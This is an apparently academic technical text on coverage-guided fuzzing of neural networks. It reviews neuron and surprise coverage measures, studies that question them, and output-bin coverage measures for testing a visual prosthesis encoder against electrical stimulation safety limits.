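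They compared it with their own one-image-at-a-time fuzzer on three sets of image classifiers. These are the results for the variant that scales each pixel's step to its permitted range:

| Benchmark | Tests per second, one at a time | Tests per second, batch | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficSigns | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
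| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batch fuzzer's throughput was 5 times the sequential fuzzer's on TrafficSigns, 34 times on CIFAR100 and 40 times on TinyImageNet. It found 3.9, 4.2 and 1.5 times as many violations, respectively. The table understates the batch fuzzer's advantage per minute, because it had 60 seconds for a whole batch while the sequential fuzzer had 60 seconds for each image.

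The TrafficSigns figures, however, are inconsistent. In a separate comparison at equal times, Zhang and Sui report that the batch fuzzer had found 34,586 more violations than the sequential fuzzer after an hour. Subtracting that from the batch fuzzer's 75,208 leaves 40,622 for the sequential fuzzer. This is more than twice the number in the table and would reduce the gain from about fourfold to less than twofold. The CIFAR100 figures are consistent.

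On TinyImageNet, running 40 times as many tests per second found only 50% more violations. Later tests increasingly repeat earlier ones, and when Zhang and Sui increased the batch size beyond ten, the number of violations per image fell because each image went through fewer rounds of alteration in the same minute. Speed is therefore a poor substitute for the number of violations when comparing fuzzers. A slow coverage measure can also use up the time saved, since the slowest one that Vekariya and colleagues timed took more than 24 times as long as the fastest.

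A prosthesis encoder would suit this design. The four safety limits are short formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for a whole batch, and the ten mutants of a seed could go through the encoder in one pass. The alterations would transfer less easily. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer chooses alterations at random, with half of the weight on gradient methods, which use the network's internal derivatives to find the most damaging pixel changes. But the prosthesis fuzzer uses only the encoder's outputs, which lets it test a manufacturer's closed model.

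### Which images a camera could deliver

A violation is more worrying if the encoder could receive the image that caused it during real use. Researchers who fuzz classifiers usually count a mutant as valid only if a person would give it the same label as the original image, because they use that label to judge whether the network is wrong. Checking an encoder against safety limits requires no label. If someone puts a hand over the camera, the frame shows nothing recognisable, but it is still an ordinary input and the stimulus has to be safe. Keeping only the mutants that people recognise would therefore reject some images that an encoder must handle, and it could also accept some that the camera cannot produce.

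Rotating an image inside a fixed frame leaves four empty corners, which software often fills with black. A person can still easily recognise the scene, but a tilted camera would capture more of the room in those corners. If an encoder exceeds its current limit because of the hard edges around the black triangles, the violation is due as much to the test method as to the encoder. Cropping the mutant from a larger photograph would avoid the problem.

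Distance bounds are the simplest way to keep mutants realistic. In DeepHunter, if an alteration changes no more than a small fraction α of the pixels, they may take any value. If it changes more, each pixel must change by less than a fraction β of the full range of 255. With α at 2% and β at 20%, a mutant of a 28 × 28 digit could change 15 pixels completely, or all 784 by up to 50 levels each. The fuzzer measures the change from the original image, so that small changes cannot add up to a large one.

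Pixel distance is a poor guide to appearance. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, but the picture looks the same. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance from a copy that has already undergone the affine transformation, so the bound doesn't limit the transformation itself. The per-pixel regions in batch fuzzing make no exception for transformations, so they would undo most of a rotation. They would also allow a faint pattern that a gradient method has tuned to the network, even though no lens or sensor is likely to reproduce it.

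Vekariya and colleagues drop distance bounds for this reason. They argue that strict bounds suit deliberate attacks but rule out changes that occur in real camera images, such as fog, rain, motion blur and shifts in lighting, which alter the whole image. Their fuzzer applies these natural corruptions instead. In one of their examples, an automatic contrast adjustment caused a network to classify a 6 in a house number as a 5, although a person could still read the 6 easily.

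Natural types of change can still produce unnatural images. Fog can be thick enough to hide everything, and a fuzzer that combines fog, rain and motion blur may produce a grey smear. The tester still needs a maximum strength for each corruption and a limit on combinations. For an implant, the designers could measure these limits directly by recording what the device's camera captures in dim rooms, in bright sun and while the wearer is walking.

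A learned validity filter would replace the tester's judgment about which mutants are valid. This second model, trained on ordinary camera images, scores how typical each mutant looks, and the fuzzer discards any that score below a cutoff. One way to build the filter is to train a network to compress and reconstruct normal images, then treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an abnormal image. The filter can score combinations of changes that no simple bound describes, but it will tend to reject whatever its training images lacked. If those images resemble the encoder's training images, the filter will remove the unfamiliar scenes on which the encoder is most likely to fail.

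Generative models produce the test image themselves. *CAGFuzz* (2019), for example, combines coverage guidance with adversarial generation, in which one network learns to make images while another learns to tell them from real ones. A good generator could turn a daytime street into the same street at night, with headlights and reflections that a brightness control cannot add. The generator has the same weakness as the filter, because it learns what is normal from a collection of pictures, and it can also introduce errors that are hard to notice.

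None of these methods reliably separates the images a camera could deliver from those it could not, and there are good reasons to test the latter too. A cracked lens, a failing sensor or a corrupted data link can send the encoder a frame unlike any in a photograph collection while the patient is still connected to the electrodes. The line noise that crashed Miller's programs was also input that no user would have typed. Downing and colleagues went furthest with a strategy that feeds the encoder completely random images instead of altering seed images.

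An implausible image can also be worth keeping at first, because it may lead to a plausible one that causes a violation. If a badly distorted picture makes an encoder overload an electrode, a tester can gradually weaken the distortion and check whether the violation still occurs.

However, implausible violations can draw attention away from the ones that matter. A designer who retrains an encoder to behave well on random static may use up effort, or lose some picture quality, to handle an input that a simple test for a broken camera could have blocked. It makes sense to run constrained and unconstrained campaigns separately and to store the starting image, the alterations and their strengths with every violation. For the most serious violations, the tester can then try to recreate the scene in front of the device's own camera.

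## Coverage measured inside the network

A fuzzer that alters images needs a rule for deciding which altered copies to keep. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code, but this rule does not work for a network, so in DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues proposed treating neurons roughly as a tester treats lines of code. A neuron is a unit in a layer that combines the numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. A fuzzer built on this idea keeps an image if it strongly activates a neuron that no earlier image strongly activated.

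Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. Programmers write each branch for a reason, so a test that enters a new branch exercises some of the program's logic for the first time. Neurons have no such readable purpose, and *NPC* (2022) points out that it is unclear whether activating more of them captures more varied behaviour.

### Five ways to count neurons

Write aₙ(x) for the activation of neuron n on image x, N for the number of neurons and T for the set of tests. Activations can be much larger in one layer than in another, so testers often rescale each layer to run from 0 to 1 before they compare a neuron with a threshold t. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that exceed the threshold on at least one test:

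NC(T) = (number of neurons with aₙ(x) > t for some x in T) / N.

Ma and colleagues added five finer measures in a 2018 tool called DeepGauge. The table below defines four of them. The fifth, top-k patterns, is based on which combinations of highly active neurons occur across the layers. The first three in the table require a profile of the network, which the tester builds by running the training images through the network and recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, lowₙ and highₙ.

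| Measure | What a test x can cover | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | the section that contains aₙ(x), out of k equal sections between lowₙ and highₙ | covered sections / (k × N) |
| Boundary | the upper edge of a neuron, if aₙ(x) > highₙ, or its lower edge, if aₙ(x) < lowₙ | covered edges / (2 × N) |
| Strong activation | the upper edge only | covered upper edges / N |
| Top-k | each neuron that is among the k most active in its layer | covered neurons / N |

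(The letter k is a number of sections in the first row and a number of neurons in the last.)

Take a layer of three neurons, A, B and C, whose activations all ranged from 0 to 1 on the training images. Set the threshold at 0.5 and divide each range into four sections, which makes 12 sections in all. Three test images arrive in turn:

| Image | A | B | C | Neuron coverage so far | Four-section coverage so far |
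|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 3/12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 7/12 |

Image 3 raises no new neuron above the threshold, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage discards it. A fuzzer guided by the four-section measure keeps it because B and C have values in sections they hadn't reached before. A's value of 1.2 lies outside all four of its sections, so it adds nothing to that measure, but it raises boundary coverage from 0 to 1/6 and strong activation coverage from 0 to 1/3.

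The settings can matter as much as the choice of measure. With a threshold of 0.05, image 1 alone covers all three neurons, so no later image can add coverage. If each neuron's range is instead divided into 1,500 sections, a common choice, almost any image early in a campaign will reach a new section, so the fuzzer keeps nearly every image.

### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise coverage in 2019, on the idea that a good test should differ from the training images. It compares test images with training images rather than counting neurons. The comparison uses the network's internal representation of an image, α(x), which is the list of all activations in one chosen layer. Two images can differ in most of their pixels and still have similar representations.

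Vekariya and colleagues guided fuzzers with three versions of the surprise score:

- The likelihood version estimates how densely the training images are packed around α(x). If f(x) is that density, the score is −log f(x), so an image in a sparse region scores high.
- The distance version is a ratio, d₁/d₂. Here d₁ is the distance from α(x) to the nearest training image in the class that the network has chosen for x, and d₂ is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class.
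- The Mahalanobis version is (α(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (α(x) − μ), where μ is the average representation of the chosen class and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the class varies. A step in a direction where the training images hardly vary counts for more than an equal step where they vary a lot.

To turn scores into coverage, the tester divides the range from 0 to some maximum U into buckets and computes the share of buckets that contain at least one test's score. Vekariya and colleagues also used a simpler measure, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which averages the plain distance between each image's representation and the centre of its class. LSCD is not a proportion, so it can exceed 100, the maximum for the other measures. It reached 193 on one set of traffic signs.

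However, their fuzzer kept a mutant whenever it scored higher than its parent, even if it filled no empty bucket. This search differs from AFL's because it rewards each step away from the training data and has no list of items to cover.

Most of these scores would not work unchanged for a prosthesis encoder, because it outputs hundreds of continuous numbers and no classes. The distance and Mahalanobis versions require the predicted class, and LSCD requires the correct class. The likelihood version would transfer, as would a Mahalanobis distance from a single centre for all the training images.

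### The case against neuron coverage

By 2019 several groups had begun to test whether higher coverage meant better tests. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, examined where failures lie in the finely divided space that these measures create. They found adversarial examples, images altered on purpose to fool a network, throughout that space, while natural images were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples could therefore succeed almost anywhere, whether or not it targeted uncovered sections. They concluded that the many faults reported in earlier high-coverage tests were more likely due to the adversarial search than to the coverage. According to Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, these 2019 experiments also found no correlation between a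 test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network misclassified. The 2019 paper was short and its study preliminary, but later and larger studies could check its explanation.

The largest of these was *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained each separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. They then computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between coverage and robustness. One of their robustness measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image must change to alter the network's answer. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less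 robust by this measure.

That correlation is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it seems, because every network for a given dataset received the same test images, so the differences in coverage were differences between networks. A fuzzer uses coverage to choose between tests for a single network. Dong and colleagues came closer to this in a second analysis, where they checked whether retraining improved robustness more when the added adversarial images had raised coverage more. They found no positive correlation for any coverage measure, and a negative one for top-k coverage on one of the two datasets.

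Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately varied coverage. To two standard adversarial attacks, they added a term with an adjustable weight that rewards an even spread of activation across a layer. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They correlated a suite's neuron coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network, for eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were both strong and positive, both from the same digit-reading network.

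For the two of the eight networks that output steering angles, the correlations ran from −0.45 to 0.30. Harel-Canada and colleagues had to divide the steering range into 2-degree intervals to decide what counted as a failure, so a tiny error that crossed into another interval counted, while a larger one within the same interval did not.

Part of the negative result comes from the study's design. An attack that has to pursue two goals will usually do worse at each, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on spreading activation rose from 0 to 100,000. A fuzzer uses coverage only to decide which random alterations to keep, rather than optimising it directly. The study is therefore strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using coverage as a filter. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider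 the measure useless.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided testing with gradient methods in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, and Yang and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiments in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. In the replication, gradient methods found more failures, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001), and retraining on images that raised coverage worked no better than retraining on other failures. A tester who can read every activation to measure neuron coverage can usually compute gradients too, and so can use the stronger method.

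Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They altered crowded street and indoor scenes and fed them to YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person. In one version, an altered image counted as a bug if detection quality dropped far enough. In the other, it also had to produce higher coverage than the original image. They then retrained the network on the bugs from each version. Retraining improved detection by between 26% and 64% on average, depending on the type of disturbance, but requiring higher coverage gave no detectable advantage with any of the three coverage measures. This requirement was looser than a fuzzer's rule for keeping inputs, because it compared each image only with its own original rather than with everything tested before.

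These studies cast doubt on the assumption that higher neuron coverage means better testing, and some researchers responded with new measures. NPC measures coverage of the paths of neurons that lead to a decision. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), proposed by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, tracks the distribution of a whole layer's outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticised NLC because adding a test can lower the coverage and because the result depends on the order of the tests. Both properties are awkward for a fuzzer, which keeps an image that raises coverage on the assumption that the rise means new behaviour. Two campaigns that ran identical tests in different orders could also report different totals.

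### Full coverage and very different costs

A coverage measure stops guiding a fuzzer once the tests have covered everything. In their 2026 batch-fuzzing experiments, Zhang and Sui tracked neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.1. On traffic signs, the one-at-a-time fuzzer and both batch versions reached 100% coverage, but both batch versions found about four times as many violations as the one-at-a-time fuzzer. In a separate comparison at equal times, the gap was about sixfold after five minutes and less than twofold after an hour. Zhang and Sui attributed the gain to throughput.

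On their other two benchmarks, coverage stayed below 100% but was still a poor guide to the number of violations. The better batch version's coverage exceeded the sequential fuzzer's by 7 percentage points on CIFAR100 and 11 on TinyImageNet, yet its lead in violations was much larger on CIFAR100.

Zhang and Sui's way of counting neurons made full coverage easier to reach. In an image network, many neurons are grouped into channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. They kept only the largest response in each channel, so one strong response in one corner of an image could cover the whole channel. Their fuzzer could continue after reaching full coverage because it also added violating images to its pool. The prosthesis fuzzer adds an image only if coverage rises, so with this measure its pool would have stopped growing, as the pool did in Xie and colleagues' campaign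 on ResNet-20.

Ordinary test images can cover nearly all the neurons before any fuzzing starts, leaving little coverage for fuzzing to add. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage reached by unaltered standard test sets. On another ResNet20, the test images covered 100% of the neurons at thresholds of 0 and 0.2, and 99% at 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced coverage to 14%, but it is hard to say why 0.75 should mark a meaningful difference in behaviour when 0.5 does not.

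Usman and colleagues also tested a small version of TaxiNet, which takes a runway image and returns the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading angle. This network had the opposite problem, with coverage of 67.65% at thresholds of both 0 and 0.2. About a third of the neurons stayed inactive on all 7,386 test images. Some of them may be unable to activate on any runway image, in which case no campaign could reach 100%.

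Vekariya and colleagues compared seven measures as guides, and the measures differed far more in cost than in results. These are the average times for a campaign of 15,000 iterations, over four datasets:

| Guiding measure | Average time |
|---|---|
| LSCD | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Likelihood surprise | 2 hours 28 minutes |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | 18 hours 35 minutes |
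| k-multisection, k = 1,500 | 2 days 4 hours 29 minutes |

The gap in running time widened with network size. On a small digit classifier, neuron coverage took 184 minutes and LSCD took 112. On VGG-16, a much larger classifier, neuron coverage took 2,406 minutes and LSCD took 126, because LSCD uses only the last layer while neuron coverage checks every neuron. Some of neuron coverage's running time is probably due to the implementation. Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer ran more than 500 tests per second on CIFAR100 while tracking neuron coverage, although on a much newer graphics processor.

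The campaigns produced similar results. On CIFAR-100, the failing images found with each of the seven guides reached 62% to 66% neuron coverage. On all four datasets, fuzzers guided by LSCD ended with higher neuron coverage than those guided by neuron coverage. Retraining on the failures helped by about the same amount whichever measure had guided the fuzzer.

Vekariya and colleagues take the similar results as a reason to choose a measure that takes little compute, which is a good reason if the tester has already decided to use coverage. But all 84 of their set-ups used some form of guidance. We would expect similar results if every measure helped equally, but also if none helped and the random alterations alone produced the results. Running some campaigns without coverage guidance would have distinguished between these explanations.

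### What internal coverage may still be good for

The measures may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar images than for finding failures. Standard test images rarely push neurons outside the range seen in training. On the four datasets used by Vekariya and colleagues, these images reached boundary coverage of only 2% to 4%, while the failing images that the fuzzers produced reached 15% to 41%. This difference does not show that boundary coverage can detect failures, since altered images that the network classified correctly may have produced equally unusual neuron activity. But it suggests that an implant's software could flag any camera frame that drives many neurons beyond their training range.

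Coverage can also help a tester choose a varied set of tests from a large collection, or find neurons that no test has activated and that the designers might remove. A separate study led by Yan (2020) found that structural measures, which count neurons, and non-structural ones such as surprise coverage complement each other. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, similarly argue that structural measures give more assurance when combined with non-structural ones. They also warn that structural measures can be burdensome, because developers retrain a model many times and must repeat the measurement each time.

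Standards also help keep these measures in use. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems, lists neuron coverage among the available measures. Usman and colleagues think structural measures are more likely than others to enter certification because they resemble the code coverage that certifiers already know. That familiarity could be misleading. If a tenth of a program's code is untested, someone can find and examine that code, but a developer could report 100% neuron coverage for ResNet20 after running only its ordinary test set.

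### Why a new internal state need not be a new action

Suppose that neurons A and B from the earlier example set the current of one electrode to 200 × (A + B) microamperes, and that each phase of the pulse lasts 2 ms. An image with A = 0.9 and B = 0.3 gives 240 µA, and so does a second image with A = 0.6 and B = 0.6. In the second image, B crosses the threshold of 0.5 for the first time, so neuron coverage rises and the fuzzer keeps the image, even though the patient would receive the same pulse.

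This is common in networks because later layers combine many neurons into fewer numbers. The last step of a network usually has the form y = Wh + b, where h lists the activations in the last hidden layer and W and b are learned weights. If a cortical encoder had 200 neurons in that layer and 60 outputs, there would be at least 140 independent directions in which h could change while y stayed the same. (An image may not be able to move h in all of them.)

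The reverse case is worse for safety testing. An image with A = 0.9 and B = 0.6 produces 300 µA and a charge of 0.6 µC per phase, just under the retinal limit of 0.628 µC. If a mutant raises A to 0.95, the charge becomes 0.62 µC, about 99% of the limit. Neither neuron has crossed the threshold or moved into another of its four sections, so neither measure records new coverage and the fuzzer discards this near miss. Raising A slightly further, to 1.0, would have produced 0.64 µC and violated the limit.

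Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising a network's neuron coverage could make its outputs less varied. They started with 30 correctly classified images of each handwritten digit and altered them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network now classified 45% of the images as "8", a digit whose images tend to activate many neurons even when unaltered. Experiments are needed to determine how often an encoder behaves this way, and Downing and colleagues tested neuron coverage on both of their encoders. A fuzzer can avoid the problem by measuring coverage of the stimulation settings instead.

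## Coverage measured on continuous outputs

Testers can measure coverage of an image classifier by counting the labels that the tests produce. If a network knows ten digits and the tests have produced seven of them, coverage is 70%. This method doesn't work for stimulation settings such as current, which can take any value in a range. *Paracosm* (2019), which describes a tool for testing self-driving cars, explains the same difficulty for quantities such as fog density. A range contains infinitely many values, so the share of them that a set of tests has tried is undefined.

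Counting every new output as new behaviour doesn't work either. Almost any change to an image shifts some current by a fraction of a microampere, so the fuzzer would keep every test. For the same reason, Odena and Goodfellow rejected this option for neuron activations. DeepConcolic, a coverage tool described in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), avoided the problem by accepting only classifiers.

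A safety tester also needs a coverage measure that depends on how large the outputs are and how they combine. For example, a 350 µA current on a retinal electrode stays within the charge limit if each phase of the pulse lasts 0.4 ms, but exceeds it if each phase lasts 2.2 ms.

### Bins for settings and bins for limits

Downing and colleagues divide each continuous range into K equal bins and count the bins that the tests reach, an idea that comes from the k-multisection measure in *DeepGauge* (2018). They proposed six measures for the prosthesis fuzzer, and the two that performed best differ in what they divide into bins.

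VO-KMOC (violation-output k-multisection output coverage) divides the settings themselves. Before fuzzing, the tester runs a set of profiling images through the encoder and records the lowest and highest value of each output o, written lo and hi. Bin k, counting from 0, then runs from lo + k(hi − lo)/K to lo + (k + 1)(hi − lo)/K. If O is the set of outputs, then

VO-KMOC(S) = (output bins reached by at least one test in S) / (K × |O|).

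VO-KMVP (violation-output k-multisection violation proportion) divides the violation proportions α(y)/c, where 1 marks the limit. Write V_A for the limits on the whole array, V_E for the limits on each electrode and I for the set of electrodes. Then

VO-KMVP(S) = (proportion bins reached by at least one test in S) / (K × (|V_A| + |V_E| × |I|)).

The bins run from a chosen minimum to a chosen maximum, and any value outside that range counts towards the nearest end bin.

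The other four measures are variants:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| VO-KMVP-V | only the VO-KMVP bins at or above the limit |
| VO-VCC | two bins for each proportion, one within the limit and one over it |
| I-KMIC | bins for the brightness of each pixel |
| I-Div-approx | bins for features that a second network extracts from the image |

I-KMIC and I-Div-approx do not use the encoder's output, so a fuzzer guided by either may keep a picture that looks new even if the electrodes would deliver exactly the same pulses as before.

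### Three tests on two electrodes

For example, the encoder for an array with two electrodes, A and B, at a fixed frequency of 20 Hz sets a current and a phase length for each electrode, which makes four outputs. If profiling gave ranges of 0 to 500 µA and 0 to 2.5 ms, then with K = 5 the current bins are 100 µA wide and the phase bins are 0.5 ms wide, for a total of 20 output bins.

This example uses the retinal charge limit of 0.628 µC on each electrode and an invented limit of 700 µA on the total current. These limits give three violation proportions, one for the charge on each of the two electrodes and one for the total current. If each proportion is divided into five bins of width 0.5, from 0 to 2.5, there are 15 bins in all. Electrode B stays at 300 µA and 0.4 ms throughout, so its charge proportion is always 0.19.

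| Test | Electrode A | Charge proportion, A | Total current proportion | VO-KMOC | VO-KMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 µA, 0.4 ms | 0.22 | 0.93 | 4/20 | 3/15 |
| 2 | 120 µA, 2.2 ms | 0.42 | 0.60 | 6/20 | 3/15 |
| 3 | 350 µA, 2.2 ms | 1.23 | 0.93 | 6/20 | 4/15 |

Test 1 fills one bin for each output and one for each proportion. In test 2, electrode A has a lower current and a longer phase than in test 1, so VO-KMOC rises and a fuzzer guided by it keeps the image. All three proportions stay in bins that test 1 already filled, so a fuzzer guided by VO-KMVP discards the image.

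Test 3 has the opposite result. It combines the current from test 1 with the phase length from test 2, and the charge rises to 23% above the limit. VO-KMVP rises because no earlier test had put A's charge in the bin from 1 to 1.5. VO-KMOC doesn't change because earlier tests had already covered each setting separately. Both fuzzers would record the violation, but only the one guided by VO-KMVP would use the image as a seed.

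Unlike NLC, neither measure can fall when the fuzzer adds a test, and neither depends on the order of the tests.

### How many seeds the bins allow

For example, with K = 10, the full retinal encoder's 675 outputs give 6,750 output bins, and its 452 violation proportions give 4,520 proportion bins. Each test that the fuzzer keeps must fill at least one empty bin, so these totals are upper limits on the number of tests it can add.

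The real number is much lower because one test can fill many bins at once. The first image alone fills 675 output bins and 452 proportion bins. Later images fill fewer, and the fuzzer needs more and more tests to find each new seed. A bin that only one mutant in 100,000 reaches takes about 100,000 tests to fill on average. Once the reachable bins are full, the pool stops growing.

Systems with fewer outputs reach this point sooner. At K = 10, a driving model that returns a steering value and a speed has 20 output bins, and a robot arm with seven outputs has 70. A tester would need a larger K for these systems, or bins for combinations of outputs.

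Some bins may also be unreachable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the main difficulty in measuring how much of a system's state space the tests have covered. If the system can reach only a small part of the space, coverage stays low however long the tests run.

If the bins run from 0 to 2, coverage of the cortical encoder cannot exceed about 61%, because tests cannot reach many of the bins. The encoder has 62 violation proportions that can vary, one for the charge on each of its 60 electrodes and two for the array. Each has ten bins, for a total of 620. The model caps the charge on an electrode at 21.76 nC, only 7% above the limit of 20.4 nC, so no test can reach the four highest charge bins on any electrode. This rules out 240 bins and leaves 380.

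Corso and colleagues describe an alternative stopping rule based on coverage growth, which is the increase in coverage divided by the number of tests added. The tester stops when growth falls below a threshold and doesn't need to know the highest reachable coverage. However, growth also falls when the fuzzer's alterations are too small to reach the remaining bins, so low growth doesn't prove that those bins are unreachable.

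### Combinations and severity

VO-KMOC counts each output separately, which makes full coverage much weaker than it sounds. In principle, ten tests could fill all 6,750 bins: the first would put every output in its lowest bin, the second would put every output in its second-lowest bin, and so on. None of these tests would set one electrode high and its neighbour low. A joint grid, with a separate cell for every combination of bins, would catch the difference but would need 10⁶⁷⁵ cells. (For the driving model it would need only 100, which is quite practical.)

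VO-KMVP covers some combinations of settings because charge and total current are each calculated from several settings. For example, the earlier stimulus that exceeded the total current limit with 90 electrodes at 70 µA can fill an empty bin even if every individual current is ordinary. But only 20 of the 4,520 bins are for limits on the whole array, so these limits can account for at most 20 seeds.

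A dangerous combination may add nothing to either measure if no limit describes it. For example, two neighbouring electrodes might each deliver 90% of the permitted charge and together overstimulate the tissue between them. A tester who suspects this can add a quantity for it. A 15 × 15 array has 420 pairs of electrodes that are adjacent in a row or column, so a limit on each pair's combined charge would add 4,200 bins at K = 10.

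Severity is harder to capture by counting bins. Downing and colleagues describe VO-KMVP as measuring depth, or how far the tests go into dangerous territory, and VO-KMOC as measuring breadth, but the VO-KMVP formula weights every bin equally. In the example, raising B's charge proportion from 0.19 to 0.6 would fill one bin, just as A's violation did, although B would still be well within its limit.

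VO-KMVP can still steer the search towards unsafe outputs indirectly, because ordinary images tend to fill the safe bins early and many of the remaining bins lie above the limits. But it does not favour worse violations within a bin. Suppose a fourth test raises A's current to 395 µA and keeps the 2.2 ms phase. The charge is 38% over the limit instead of 23%, but it falls in the same bin, and so does the total current. Neither coverage measure rises, so both fuzzers discard the worst violation so far. Above the highest bin, a charge of three times the limit and a charge of ten times the limit count as the same result.

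### Choosing K and the range

If K is too small, the seeds fill nearly every bin and the fuzzer adds almost no images. If K is too large, nearly every image reaches a new bin and the fuzzer adds it. Downing and colleagues note that at these extremes, coverage guidance becomes one of the two basic strategies in their study, never adding mutants or always adding them. They chose K for their own measures in short pilot runs, judging each value by the number and type of violations the fuzzer found. For the neuron measures, they kept settings from earlier work, which were not tuned for these encoders in the same way.

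The large number of outputs makes K hard to choose, because the fuzzer keeps a test if any one of its 675 outputs lands in an empty bin. If each output independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the fuzzer would keep 1 − 0.99⁶⁷⁵, or 99.9%, of its tests. At a chance of 0.1% it would keep 49%, and at 0.01% it would keep 6.5%. The actual shares would be lower because real outputs are far from independent. Brightening an image, for example, may raise many currents together. Even so, a K that works for a model with two outputs may let the fuzzer keep almost every test for a model with hundreds.

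The position of the bins matters too. With five bins between 0 and 2, the middle one runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so a safe stimulus and a violation can share it. The first violation on an electrode might then not fill a new bin. VO-VCC avoids this by using two bins with a maximum of 2, which puts the boundary between them at the limit of 1.

In VO-KMOC, the profiling images determine the bins, so one outlier can make them too wide. If an electrode normally receives up to 100 µA but a single profiling image produces 1,000 µA, ten bins will each be 100 µA wide, and nearly all ordinary currents will fall in the lowest one. An output that never changes during profiling has a range of zero and can't be divided into bins.

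A profile that is too narrow causes a different problem, because the published formula for VO-KMOC has no rule for values outside the profiled range. Read literally, the formula does not count a current higher than any in the profile, although such currents are among the most interesting to a safety tester. The tester could add a bin at each end of the range, much as boundary coverage does for neurons, or replace the profiled range with the range the hardware can deliver.

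Fixed ranges also make scores easier to compare. Two encoders can both reach 60% VO-KMOC even if testing produced currents up to 100 µA in one and up to 500 µA in the other. With VO-KMVP, a proportion of 1 means the same thing for every encoder tested against the same limits.

### Distance instead of bins

Bins also don't reflect how far apart two outputs are. With edges every 100 µA, currents of 99 and 101 µA fall in different bins, while 101 and 199 µA share one. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), the preprint that introduced NLC, objects to dividing neuron activations for a similar reason and recommends measuring their spread and correlations directly. However, spread is an awkward guide for a fuzzer because it can fall when a test reaches a new value. Outputs of 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, and adding an output of 5 lowers it to about 17.

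Odena and Goodfellow's rule uses distance instead. The fuzzer stores a list of numbers for each test it keeps, and it keeps a new test if that test's list is more than a chosen distance L from the nearest stored list. They designed the rule for activations, but found that tracking the logits, the final scores from which a classifier picks its label, was often enough. Applying the rule to stimulation settings would therefore require little change.

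In the two-electrode example, we can divide each setting by its range so that currents and phase lengths count equally. Test 3 is then 0.46 from test 2 and 0.72 from test 1. Distance takes all the settings into account together, so with L = 0.4 the fuzzer would keep test 3, a violation that VO-KMOC missed.

Odena and Goodfellow tested the distance rule on a digit classifier they had trained with deliberately bad arithmetic, searching for images that made it return something other than a number. Their fuzzer succeeded in all ten runs, while random search with 100,000 samples failed in all ten. In a separate 24-hour test on a small language model, the fuzzer produced six of ten forbidden words and random search produced one. Both methods made the model repeat words, so guidance gave no advantage in finding that failure. It is unclear how much of the fuzzer's advantage came from the distance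 rule and how much from building on earlier mutants.

Distance becomes less useful with hundreds of outputs. If all 675 retinal settings change by 5% of their range, the total distance is 0.05 × √675 = 1.3. If one setting goes from its minimum to its maximum and the others stay the same, the distance is only 1. A faint change across the array therefore counts as more novel than a single overloaded electrode, which a tester would want to find. The rule also has no natural maximum, so it can select seeds but can't give a coverage score between 0 and 1.

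Testers can get a smoother score by first reducing the output to a few quantities. In *Coverage Explorer*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) place a bell curve around each test and measure the area under the upper outline of all the curves. In their example, tests at 20 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 give a score of about 2. A third test at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps the one at 20. Adding a test never lowers the score, and an exact repeat leaves it unchanged.

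For the prosthesis, a tester might apply this score to total current and the highest charge on any electrode. If the fuzzer used the score instead of coverage to decide which tests to keep, the tester would have to set a minimum increase, because almost any test that isn't an exact repeat raises the score slightly.

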